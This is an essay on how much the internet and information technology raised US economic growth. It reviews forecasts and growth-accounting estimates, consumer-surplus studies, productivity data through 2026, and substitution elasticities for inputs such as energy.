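Paul Krugman, then a professor at MIT, made a bolder argument in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), a column for the technology magazine *Red Herring*. He argued that technology had advanced less than people thought. The futurist Herman Kahn had listed 100 innovations he considered very likely by 2000, and by Krugman's count only about a third had arrived, mainly in information processing. Krugman also thought that people confused the power of computers with their usefulness, and gave the example of word processing, which he said had not fundamentally improved since the late 1980s.

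Krugman then made the small-share argument. Silicon Valley employed about a third of 1% of American workers, and IT as a whole no more than 3% or 4%. But counting workers understates IT's share of the economy, because IT companies sell a lot per worker. The Commerce Department put IT's share of output at least twice as high.

In a list of predictions beside the column, he wrote that the growth of the internet would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He also predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

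Krugman was criticizing Metcalfe's law, which enthusiasts cited to argue that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so ten times the users give 110 times the possible connections. Krugman was right that most of those connections are worthless, and Odlyzko later made a similar criticism. But that doesn't mean growth will stop, because a new user needs only a few friends or useful websites to have a good reason to join.

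Krugman's prediction about inflation rested on a better argument but also failed. Wages were rising by almost 5% a year, and he thought productivity was growing by 1.5% at most, so the labour cost of each unit of output had to rise by about 3.5%. He expected inflation of more than 3% in 1999 and thought it could easily top 4%. With productivity growth of 3%, the same calculation gives a rise of 2%, and American consumer prices rose by 2.2% that year. Krugman had also predicted that productivity growth would fall, and it didn't (Econlib, 2010). He later conceded that he had been wrong to doubt the productivity boom (Econlib, 2014).

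In a newspaper column 25 years after the prediction, Krugman admitted that he had also been wrong about the internet "petering out", but he still thought the skeptics had won the argument about the economy. Comparing 25-year periods, he found no great productivity boom after the rise of the internet, only a modest, short-lived improvement between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. He wrote that most of what people consume is still physical goods and services delivered in person, and asked whether broadband had made more difference than the washing machine.

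The washing machine is a much more generous comparison than the fax machine. Nobody seems to have measured the fax machine's effect on the economy, so Krugman's original claim is hard to test. But an invention could easily matter more than the fax and still have no visible effect on long-run growth. His later position is stronger because it no longer depends on people losing interest in the internet.

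### Robert Gordon and the great inventions

Gordon (2000), in *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions*, looked for the sources of the productivity revival. Output per hour had grown 1.35 percentage points a year faster in 1995–99 than in 1972–95. He attributed 0.54 points of this to the economic boom, since companies get more out of their workers when demand is strong. The other 0.81 points came from faster progress in making durable goods, including computers. He found no lasting improvement in the remaining 88% of the private economy.

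A small industry can have a visible effect on national growth. An industry that makes up 12% of the economy adds 0.81 points if its productivity grows nearly 7 points a year faster than before. Gordon objected that the gains stayed with the companies that made computers and did not spread to the companies that used them.

He then compared computers and the internet with inventions of 1860 to 1900 such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective* (2000) summarises his view that the earlier inventions made possible the rapid productivity growth of 1910 to 1970. Electric light lengthened the usable day, and cars and trucks replaced horses. He argued that the internet mostly provided existing information and entertainment in a new form. He also thought computers were running into diminishing returns. A secretary who exchanged a typewriter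 for a word processor no longer had to retype whole pages, but a faster computer saved her very little additional time.

Gordon also doubted that companies' spending on the internet measured its value to the country. The bookseller Borders, for example, built a website to keep customers from moving to Amazon. The site could be worth a lot to Borders, but much of that value was business it would otherwise have lost to a competitor. Some other online activity duplicated mail-order catalogues that companies still printed, and some was employees trading shares during working hours.

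Gordon's point about spending was sound, but some of his evidence soon went out of date. He noted that paper use was rising, but Americans have since cut their use of newsprint and printing paper by more than half. His comparison was also uneven, because he could judge electricity by a century of results, including uses nobody had foreseen in its first years, while the commercial internet was about five years old. The golden age he described began decades after the inventions he credited for it.

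### Robert Litan and Alice Rivlin's estimate

Litan and Rivlin, economists at the Brookings Institution, tried to measure how much the internet might save each part of the economy. They asked specialists to study the companies and organisations that used it most intensively in eight sectors, then estimate how much productivity would rise over five years as others copied them. In *Beyond the Dot.coms* (2001), Litan and Rivlin call the results "educated guesses".

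| Sector | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Health care | up to $20 billion a year from processing insurance claims online |
| Manufacturing | costs 1% to 2% lower after five years, worth $50 billion to $100 billion |
| Car making | costs about 11% lower, as a one-time gain |
| Retailing | no significant effect on productivity |

Most of the savings came from routine office work. A paper health insurance claim cost $10 to $15 to process. Existing electronic systems could process one for $2 to $4, and web-based companies hoped to do it for a few cents. Governments could answer questions and accept tax returns online, and trucking companies could find loads for half-empty trucks.

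The manufacturing estimate started from Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, which put its own savings at more than 5%. Andrew McAfee of Harvard assumed that other manufacturers would save 1% to 2%. He was right to use a much lower figure, because Cisco was an unusually skilled user and had an interest in telling customers that its products saved money. The range of $50 billion to $100 billion implies that he applied those percentages to costs of about $5 trillion. That was half of GDP, although manufacturers generated much less than half of national income. For a real gain in productivity, sales are still the correct weight, as with the farmer and the baker. But if a manufacturer merely paid its suppliers less, the saving was a transfer between companies, which Rivlin and Litan warn against counting.

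Sullivan's Reuters report, *Internet will boost productivity growth*, puts the savings across all sectors at $125 billion to $251 billion. In an economy of $10 trillion, that is 1.25% to 2.5% of output. If the savings arrive evenly over five years, they add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which matches the book's range. According to Sullivan, Litan also said that a worker on the average wage of $36,000 would gain $2,500 a year. But the productivity estimate implies a gain of only $450 to $900 after five years, and reaching $2,500 would take more than 13 years at the higher rate.

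Rivlin and Litan discuss the small-share objection. Skeptics pointed out that online sales were only about $100 billion between businesses and $20 billion to consumers, in a private economy of $6 trillion. But a hospital that processes claims more cheaply becomes more productive without selling anything online. Their estimate of the internet's effect is therefore 5 to 10 times what the simplest small-share calculation would have given for making internet access free.

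The effect is still modest. In *The "New Economy"*, her comment at a 2001 Federal Reserve conference, Rivlin said that many of the gains were one-time and would arrive gradually, so they would raise growth only temporarily. She added that economists had failed to predict both the slowdown after 1973 and the recovery after 1995.

### Which claims proved right?

Share prices were the worst guide. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had fallen 78% by October 2002. Greenspan had judged share prices separately from productivity. In December 1996 he asked how anyone would know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high, and over the next few years he became more confident about productivity.

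Others used share prices as evidence of economic importance. *Krugman critiques Dow 36K* (Hanson, 2000) records an online exchange from May 2000 in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom answered Krugman's fax comparison by suggesting that Cisco alone was worth more than the world's whole fax machine industry. Hanson replied that Krugman was allowing himself "a little hyperbole". Cisco may well have been worth more than the fax industry even after its shares collapsed, but its market value reflected the profits investors expected, which could change even if people used the internet just as much.

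A technology can also help the economy while its investors lose money. Rivlin and Litan expected consumers to be the main winners because competition forces companies to pass savings on to them. When telecoms companies went bankrupt, their cables stayed in the ground, and new owners could buy them cheaply. Rivlin thought the Nasdaq crash was no guide to how IT would eventually affect productivity.

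| Forecast | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly one billion internet users by 2005 (Margherio and colleagues) | use | about one billion |
| Internet growth slows drastically (Krugman) | use | users rose about tenfold from 1998 to 2005 |
| Online sales unlikely to pass 10% of retail sales in the foreseeable future (Joseph Bailey, for Rivlin and Litan) | use | stayed below 10% until about 2019 |
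| Cisco worth over $500 billion (investors, March 2000) | share prices | fell by more than 80% by late 2002 |
| World economy doubles every dozen years (Schwartz and Leyden) | growth | took about twice as long |
| US productivity growth drops sharply in 1998 (Krugman) | productivity | stayed high |

Enthusiasts were mostly right about the number of users but badly wrong about how fast traffic grew. Doubters made their worst mistakes in predicting what people would do online. Even Coffman and Odlyzko, who were careful about traffic, thought streaming audio and video were unlikely to dominate it, but video now makes up most of it.

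National productivity followed neither the boom that Schwartz and Leyden predicted nor the immediate slump that Krugman predicted. It kept growing quickly for a few more years and then slowed, which fits Litan and Rivlin's estimate better, but they could not separate the internet's contribution from that of other changes at the time. The small-share argument could hold even if the internet became popular, so Krugman could have predicted a billion users and still doubted that they would make the economy grow much faster.

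## How much did the internet add to economic growth?

Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.1% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.6% from 2004 to 2012, according to *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013). Most Americans first went online during the fast period, so the internet looks like a probable cause. Economists have estimated how much information technology (IT) as a whole added to growth, because the statistics that go back far enough combine computers, software and communications equipment. The internet accounts for only part of that contribution.

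### How growth accounting works

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve Board, made some of the best-known estimates. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per hour into parts:

y = s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + … + sₙkₙ + wq + a

Here y is growth in output per hour, kᵢ is growth in capital of type i per hour worked, and sᵢ is that capital's share of national income. Workers' skills grow at rate q, and labour's share of income is w. The remainder, a, is growth in total factor productivity.

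Economists first have to count the computers, adjusting for how powerful each one is. If a new PC is twice as powerful as a three-year-old model, two of the old machines count as one new one. Companies kept getting more computing power for the same money, so the measured quantity of computers grew much faster than spending on them.

Each kind of capital then needs a weight. Nobody can observe what a company's computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel assumed that companies invest until every kind of capital earns the same return after costs. In 1997 that return was about 4%. A PC also lost about 30% of its value to depreciation that year and 34% to falling prices, so to be worth owning it had to earn 68% of its value, or $680 for a $1,000 PC. A building that loses 3% of its value a year would have to earn only $70 for each $1,000. Computers therefore have a larger weight than their small share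 of the capital stock suggests.

Computer hardware's contribution to output growth is the growth rate of the hardware stock multiplied by the share of income it earns. In the early 1990s the stock grew by 17.5% a year and earned 1.4% of income, so it added 0.24 percentage points a year to output growth. In the late 1990s the stock grew by 36% a year and earned 1.8% of income, so it added about 0.6 points a year.

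Finally, the economist divides total factor productivity growth among industries, using the same sales weights as Hulten's theorem. Oliner and Sichel estimated each industry's productivity from its prices. If chip prices fall sharply while chipmakers pay about the same for labour and materials, chipmakers must be producing much more from their inputs, or they would go out of business.

IT can raise growth in three ways. Companies that make computers and chips become more productive, companies elsewhere give their workers more computers, and companies that own computers find better ways to organise their work. Growth accounting gives fairly direct estimates of the first two effects, but it counts the third in total factor productivity for the rest of the economy, along with the effects of everything else that changed.

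### Estimates for the late 1990s

Oliner and Sichel found that output per hour grew by 1.61% a year in 1991–95 and 2.66% in 1996–99. They divided the increase as follows.

| Source of faster growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Productivity in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Productivity in making other chips | 0.11 |
| More of other kinds of capital | 0.04 |
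| Workers' skills | −0.13 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| Total (rounded) | 1.05 |

IT capital and the production of computers contributed 0.72 percentage points, about two-thirds of the increase. Oliner and Sichel (1994) had used much the same method to answer Solow's remark about computers missing from the productivity statistics, and concluded that nobody should have expected computer hardware to add much to growth in the 1980s. By the late 1990s, computers accounted for a larger share of income, and their stock was growing twice as fast as in the early 1990s.

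The estimates depended on assumptions that nobody could check directly. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware added 0.58 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–98. Karl Whelan got 0.82 by assuming that old computers stay fully productive until their owners scrap them. Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they counted the services of owner-occupied houses as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the economy. Michael Kiley, looking at 1985–98, got minus 0.27. He assumed that installing computers disrupts work so much that the costs exceed the benefits while investment is booming. Oliner and Sichel objected that this theory implies a sharp drop in support and training costs after the boom, whereas old computer systems also need a lot of support.

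Later data changed the totals. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) found that IT accounted for more than all of the speed-up in productivity growth in 1995–2000. Byrne and colleagues extended the period of fast growth to 2004 and found that IT accounted for about half of the speed-up.

| Estimate | Periods compared | Speed-up (points a year) | Part due to IT |
|---|---|---|---|
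| Oliner and Sichel (2000) | 1991–95 and 1996–99 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Oliner and colleagues (2007) | 1973–95 and 1995–2000 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Byrne and colleagues (2013) | 1974–95 and 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 0.73 |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from the years after 2000. Productivity growth rose to 2.9% a year in 2000–06, even though investment in IT slumped and many analysts expected growth to slow. IT's contribution fell by 0.7 percentage points, but total factor productivity growth outside the IT industries rose by 0.8 points.

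According to Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2008), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, early studies found IT relatively unimportant, and economists recognised it as an important source of growth only after the investment boom of the late 1990s. Oliner and colleagues report that Jorgenson's latest estimates, made separately, also show IT driving the speed-up of 1995–2000 and contributing less afterwards.

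### Did IT make other industries more productive?

In Byrne and colleagues' figures, total factor productivity growth outside the IT industries was 0.77 percentage points a year higher after 1995. IT explains about half of the speed-up in output per hour (0.73 points a year) if it caused none of that increase, and nearly all of the speed-up (1.50 points) if it caused all of it. Over nine years, those contributions would make output per hour about 7% and 14% higher, respectively.

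There is some evidence that IT helped. Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* compared industries and described an emerging consensus that both making and using IT had contributed substantially. In the 1990s, productivity growth increased more in industries that had invested heavily in IT. Companies may need years to reorganise around new computers, so the gains after 2000 could be a delayed result of equipment bought in the 1990s.

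Companies' spending on reorganisation supports this view too. When a retailer's staff spend a year redesigning its supply chain, the national accounts count their wages as a cost but don't count the new system as an asset. When Oliner and colleagues counted such systems as investment, their estimates of growth were higher than the published figures for 1995–2000 and lower for the years after 2000, because companies built many of these systems in the 1990s and fewer later.

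But Oliner and colleagues found no link between IT capital and changes in industries' productivity growth after 2000. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains over the next few years, which suggests that companies were cutting costs under pressure. A company can lay off its least useful workers without new technology, but only once. IT probably accounts for some of the 0.77 points, but attributing all of them to IT is hard to defend.

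### How a small industry had a large effect

Semiconductors are the clearest example of a small industry adding a lot to growth. Chip sales averaged only 0.9% of business output in 1996–99, but Oliner and Sichel estimate that chipmakers' productivity grew by 45% a year. By Hulten's theorem, that added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth. This was about two-thirds of the 0.62 points added by all business outside computers and chips, where productivity grew by 0.63% a year.

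An industry with 2% of output, such as electricity on the lower estimate, would have to become 20% more productive every year to do the same, which is far faster than any power station has improved.

Chips' share of output also rose as they became cheaper, from 0.3% in 1974–90 to 0.9% in 1996–99, because buyers responded to lower prices by buying so many more. If buyers had wanted a fixed number of chips and the price had fallen by 40% a year, the share would have dropped from 0.9% to about 0.2% in three years, and most of the effect on growth would have disappeared with it.

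The 45% figure may be too high because the method counts any fall in prices that input costs don't explain as better technology. Oliner and colleagues point out that later research found chipmakers' profit margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, which explains part of the fall in prices.

The small-share argument still holds after this episode, because chip and computer manufacturing improved at a rate with few precedents. This allowed the industries that produce IT to add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, even though they never reached 7% of American business output.

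### Why the effect faded after 2004

By 2004–12 the contribution of IT had fallen slightly below its level before 1995.

| Contribution to growth in output per hour (points a year) | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Productivity in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
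| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Total | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

One reason is that manufacturers moved abroad. The share of business output that came from making computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. When a factory in Taiwan cuts the cost of making a chip, the gain counts toward Taiwan's productivity. Americans benefit from cheaper imports, but their own industry's productivity does not rise.

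Companies also added computers more slowly, and the contribution of computer hardware fell from 0.38 points a year to 0.12. Gordon took the slowdown as evidence that the IT revolution was mostly over.

Byrne and colleagues accepted that the contribution had faded but thought the technology was still improving. Chipmakers were still shrinking the parts on a chip by 30% about every two years, and the performance of Intel's processors had improved by about 30% a year since 2001. The official price index showed processor prices hardly falling in 2012, but the researchers thought it relied on list prices that Intel no longer cut when better chips came out. A new Federal Reserve index, which included their estimates, fell by 36% a year between 2006 and 2011.

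If they are right, a technology can keep improving quickly while its effect on a country's growth shrinks, because the country makes less of it. But growth in the rest of business slowed by as much as IT's contribution fell. If reorganising around computers caused the earlier surge there, most of those gains came only once, as Rivlin and Litan had expected of the internet.

### How much of this was the internet?

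All these figures include accounting software, mainframes and robots' control systems that would have been useful without the internet. Oliner and Sichel made one separate estimate for the internet, covering only online buying and selling. They used a high figure for online sales in 1999, $135 billion, which included sales between businesses. Books and CDs cost 9% to 16% less online than in shops, so they assumed that selling online saved 10% of the resources. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, it added about 0.05 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

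The contribution of communications equipment, much of which carried internet traffic, also rose by 0.05 points a year. Together these account for about 0.1 points of the 1.05-point speed-up. Some companies also bought computers and software mainly to get online. If that explains half the increase in those purchases, the internet's contribution rises to about 0.3 points. This rough calculation leaves out any improvements in how companies organised their work, but the result fits Litan and Rivlin's forecast of 0.25 to 0.5 points.

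Studies of broadband disagree much more. In *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (2011), Nina Czernich, Oliver Falck and colleagues compared 25 rich countries between 1996 and 2007. Growth might itself increase broadband use, so they used only the part of broadband's spread that they could predict from older telephone and cable television networks. They found that ten more broadband subscriptions per hundred people raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

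It is hard to believe that this effect is lasting. The United States gained about 20 subscriptions per hundred people between 2000 and 2007, which on these estimates should have raised its annual growth rate by 1.8 to 3 percentage points, roughly doubling it. But growth in those years was slower than in the late 1990s. Countries that had good telephone networks in the 1990s may have had other advantages that also helped them grow.

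Shane Greenstein and Ryan McDevitt got a far smaller number in *The Broadband Bonus* (2009) because they looked only at households. When a household switched from dial-up to broadband, it stopped paying for dial-up and often for a second telephone line, so only the extra spending was new. They estimated that broadband had created $8.3 billion to $10.6 billion of new GDP by 2006, less than 0.1% of total GDP, and that users had gained another $4.8 billion to $6.7 billion in benefits beyond what they paid. The GDP estimate is based on households' payments for access, so it leaves out productivity gains at companies that used broadband.

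Local evidence suggests that those productivity gains were real but uneven. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) found that companies' use of advanced internet technology was associated with faster wage growth in only about 6% of American counties, which were already rich, educated and full of IT-intensive businesses. Comparing counties can't show how much the internet raised growth nationally, because workers and companies may have moved to the successful counties from elsewhere.

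The internet most plausibly added a few tenths of a percentage point a year to US economic growth for about a decade, which would leave output perhaps 1% to 4% higher than without it.

### The size of the digital economy

The internet's share of the economy depends on what economists include. In 2018 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, published its first estimates of the "digital economy", which it put at 6.5% of GDP in 2016. It later broadened its definition to include more online trade, and put the digital economy at $2.6 trillion, or 10% of GDP, in 2022.

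| Activity | Share of US output |
|---|---|
| Internet access, 2000 | about 0.25% of GDP |
| Producing computers, software, communications equipment and chips, at the peak | just under 7% of business output |
| Digital economy, 2022 | 10% of GDP |

The bureau counts hardware, software, telecommunications, cloud computing and retailers' margins on online sales as digital. The margin on a pair of shoes ordered on a website is included, even though warehouse workers pack the shoes and a driver delivers them. But the work a bank's own staff do on its app mostly counts as banking.

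Between 2017 and 2022 the digital economy grew by about 7% a year after inflation, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy. Because it made up 10% of GDP, it contributed about 0.7 percentage points of that 2.2%. Without it, growth would have been above 1.5%, because many of its workers would have produced something else and online sales often replace sales in shops.

### Does GDP miss the benefit?

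People pay nothing to search the web, watch most online videos or look up a route. Advertisers pay for many of these services, and GDP treats advertising as a cost of selling other products. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so GDP doesn't include their work. Many people therefore argue that the internet has made us much richer in ways the statistics don't measure.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, tried to measure the missing benefit. They asked Americans whether they would give up a service for a given sum, and varied the sum between people. For Facebook, they made the choice real for about one in 200 participants, who were paid only if they stayed off the site for a month. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. For other services, the choice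 was hypothetical.

| Service | Median payment to give it up for a year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Instant messaging | $155 |

These sums add up to about $32,000 a year, more than half of American GDP per person. We shouldn't take that total literally. Nobody actually had to give up search engines, and people who can't imagine doing their job without one may name almost any figure. The median answer for search had been $14,760 a year earlier, and search engines probably didn't become nearly a fifth more valuable in twelve months.

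Even when people are actually paid to give up a service, the amount they ask for can be a poor guide to how much better off the service makes them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left reported being slightly happier, and afterwards they wanted less money to stay away.

GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus from older goods. A household would pay far more than its water bill to keep running water, and a patient with pneumonia would pay far more than the price of a course of penicillin. Counting the surplus from the internet but not from plumbing and antibiotics would overstate recent growth relative to earlier growth. GDP has become more misleading only if the surplus it omits is growing faster now than it used to.

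*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019) estimated that including the benefit of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. That is a lot for one website, about as much as halving the cost of electricity over 25 years would have added if electricity were 4% of output. But it would take about ten new services of the same value to make up for a slowdown of one percentage point.

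If US productivity had kept growing after 2004 at its earlier pace, output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or roughly $9,300 per person, according to Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, official statistics would have to be missing that much output. The largest estimate Syverson could find of the consumer surplus from the internet was less than a third of that amount.

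His other evidence does not depend on anyone's guess about the value of a search engine:

- Productivity growth slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown had no clear connection with how much IT they made or used.
- To supply even a modest part of the missing output, the industries that make IT and provide internet services would have had to grow several times as fast as the statistics show.
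- If companies were paying workers to make things they then gave away, national income should have risen above measured output. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

Syverson's conclusion still looks right, though less overwhelmingly than in 2017, because the 2019 experiments produced much larger values than the studies he reviewed. If all 250 million American adults valued online services at $32,000 a year, the total would be $8 trillion, far more than the missing $3 trillion. But search and email make up $26,000 of the $32,000, and both were already in wide use by 2004, so they can explain little of a slowdown that began afterwards. The other services come to about $1.6 trillion, or half the missing amount, even if every adult used all of them and people's answers to the hypothetical questions were accurate.

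David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found large errors in the official price indexes for IT products, which had missed much of the improvement in quality. But similar errors existed before 2004, when the United States made more of these products itself. Correcting them raised measured growth more before 2004 than afterwards, making the slowdown slightly worse. Byrne and his colleagues also argued that free online services mostly make people's leisure time more enjoyable, which is a real benefit but doesn't mean that businesses produce more per hour.

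So GDP understates how much the internet has benefited people, perhaps by a lot. But this doesn't mean that the slowdown after 2004 was an illusion, or that the internet raised the growth of business output by more than a few tenths of a percentage point.

### The productivity record up to 2026

Experts did not predict the long slowdown. In 2007 Oliner and colleagues expected output per hour to grow by about 2.25% a year, within a range of roughly 1.5% to 3%. Between 2007 and 2019 it grew by 1.5% a year, the bottom of that range. In the Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels studied 65 American industries since the Second World War and found the same revival from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, followed by a return to slow growth.

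Productivity growth has since picked up again. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour has risen by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, 0.7 points faster than before. It is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the previous rate. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), in the Polish business daily Parkiet, gives revised annual growth figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, growth was 2.1%.

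The headline figure of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026 is an annual rate based on three months of data, and such figures can change a lot when revised. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 1.4% for the second quarter, and three months later the bureau raised it to 2.1%.

A rate of 2.2% is much higher than that of the 2010s but well below the 3.1% of 1995–2004. It is almost exactly the American average since 1889, which Byrne and colleagues put at 2.25%. AI may explain some of the recent improvement, but the period this rate covers began three years before ChatGPT came out.

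## When does a small share understate what a technology will do?

In 1977 the energy economists William Hogan and Alan Manne used a fable to illustrate the argument that an input with a small share of the economy has a small effect, and asked when that argument fails. They compared the economy to a stew made from one elephant and one rabbit, with energy as the rabbit. The stew tastes of elephant, so a little more or less rabbit should hardly matter. But a factory can't run without power, whereas a cook can leave the rabbit out. In their *Energy-economy interactions* (1979), the later printing of the fable, energy's effect on the economy depends on how the other inputs respond when energy becomes scarce or plentiful.

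### A worked example

Economists measure that response by the elasticity of substitution. If the price of energy rises by 1% relative to other inputs and firms respond by using 0.5% less energy per unit of those inputs, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of 0 means firms need the inputs in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. At 1, an input's share of costs stays constant when its price changes. Above 1, a cheaper input replaces others so readily that its share of costs grows.

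If the elasticity is the same at every price, the effect on output is:

Y₁ / Y₀ = [ s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s) ]^(−1/(1−σ))

Y₀ and Y₁ are output before and after the change, s is the input's original share of costs, p is its new price divided by its old one, and σ is the elasticity. The country's total labour and capital stay the same but can move freely between industries. When σ is 1, the formula becomes p^(−s).

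If an input that makes up 2% of costs becomes ten times cheaper, p is 0.1. With fixed proportions, the cost of producing everything then falls from 1 to 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 = 0.982, so the same workers and machines can produce 1/0.982 = 1.018 times as much, a rise of about 1.8%. If σ is 2, the bracket is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 = 1.18 and the exponent is 1, so output rises by 18%.

| Elasticity | Output if ten times cheaper | Input's new share of costs | Output if ten times dearer | Input's new share of costs |
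|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.8% | 0.2% | −15% | 17% |
| 0.5 | +2.8% | 0.6% | −8.1% | 6.1% |
| 1 | +4.7% | 2% | −4.5% | 2% |
| 2 | +18% | 17% | −1.8% | 0.2% |

(The 4.7% is slightly below the 4.8% that Simon's Cobb–Douglas function gives for a 90% fall in price, because here the price falls relative to wages and there it falls relative to goods.)

In the top row, the loss from scarcity is about eight times the gain from plenty. A baker who spends 2 cents on yeast for each dollar loaf can save at most 2 cents if yeast becomes free. If the price of yeast rises tenfold and he can't bake without it, the loaf costs 18 cents more to make, and the cost can keep rising without limit. The bottom row shows the reverse. If he has a good substitute for yeast, a high price does little harm because he stops buying it.

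The gain also has a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1, but not when it is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, making the input free raises output by only 4.1%. With an elasticity of 2, making it a hundred times cheaper nearly triples output, and the input ends up with two-thirds of all spending. In that case, the small initial share greatly understates the gain, but only because the cheaper input has taken over work that other inputs used to do.

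The elasticity hardly matters for moderate price changes. Halving the price of the same input raises output by 1.4% at an elasticity of 1 and by only 2.0% at an elasticity of 2. Nuclear engineers in the 1960s hoped for savings of about half or less, so Hogan and Manne's point does not justify the grander forecasts for atomic power. The elasticity does matter for a technology that might make something ten or a hundred times cheaper.

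The formula is also least reliable for changes that large. *Macroeconomic Consistency Issues in E3 Modeling* (Ghersi and Hourcade, 2006) returned to the fable and found that standard constant-elasticity functions can give badly wrong cost estimates when the economy moves far from its starting point. An elasticity estimated from price changes of 20% or 50% may not hold after a tenfold change.

### How easily can an economy replace energy?

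In the 1970s, American planners wanted to know how much output the country would lose by using less energy, which depended heavily on the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. Suppose energy is 5% of costs and a country halves its energy use while its labour and capital stay the same. Output falls by 3.4% if the elasticity is 1, 4.8% if it is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.2, and 31% if it is 0.1. The National Academies' *Slowing the Growth of Energy Consumption*, part of a large study of the country's energy future, warned that the choice of elasticity made the difference between a "negligible and profound" loss of growth.

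Past data couldn't settle the choice, because Americans' response to the oil price rise of 1973–74 fitted a small long-run elasticity with quick adjustment about as well as a large one with slow adjustment. The two versions' forecasts of energy use in 2010 differed by almost a factor of two. The study's demand panel thought the economy could grow by 2% a year whether energy use per dollar of output halved by 2010 or rose by 20% to 30%. In fact, it roughly halved, and output grew by nearly 3% a year. Some of the fall came from a shift towards services and imported goods, but the halving is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero.

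An economy can substitute capital for energy even if no factory can. Chichilnisky and Heal's *Energy-Capital Substitution* (1983) models an economy in which every industry needs energy and capital in fixed proportions. When energy becomes more expensive, so do goods that take a lot of it, and consumers buy other things. Industries that use more capital and less energy then expand, so the country as a whole substitutes capital for energy. But at high enough energy prices, buyers in the model become so much poorer that the country uses less capital as well.

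Measured energy shares suggest that the elasticity is low in the short run and higher in the long run. *Technology and Energy Substitution* (Çakır Melek and Orak, 2023) estimates that coal, oil and natural gas accounted for between 1% and 8% of US output from 1963 to 2019. The share followed the price of energy, jumping after the first oil shock, collapsing in the 1980s, rising again in the 2000s and falling in the mid-2010s. This is what we would expect if firms can do little at first to reduce their energy use. But the share had no clear trend over the whole period, even though the real price of energy rose, which suggests that over decades firms found ways to use less.

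Better machines seem to have been the main way the economy limited energy's share of income. Çakır Melek and Orak find that businesses use equipment and energy together in the short run but substitute one for the other in the long run. By 2019 American businesses had about 80 times as much equipment as in 1963, adjusted for quality, and without that growth energy would probably have taken a larger share of income. Substitution also became easier after the mid-1970s, when energy was expensive and inventors were patenting more low-carbon technology, though the timing alone doesn't prove that high prices were the cause.

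This difference between the short and long run is another reason why scarcity hurts more than plenty helps. An embargo can cut supplies within weeks, when the elasticity is close to zero. New power stations take decades to spread, and by then the elasticity is nearer 1. The table's row with an elasticity of 1 is therefore a fairer guide to nuclear power or fusion than the row with fixed proportions.

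### The oil shocks of the 1970s

Hulten's theorem multiplies a change in an industry's productivity by the industry's share before the change. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended it to larger shocks. In the published version of their paper (2019), Baqaee and Farhi prove that the first correction to the theorem depends on only one thing, how much the shock changes the industry's own share. A forecaster who knows the share before and after can use the average:

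Δ log Y ≈ ½ (λ_before + λ_after) × Δ log A

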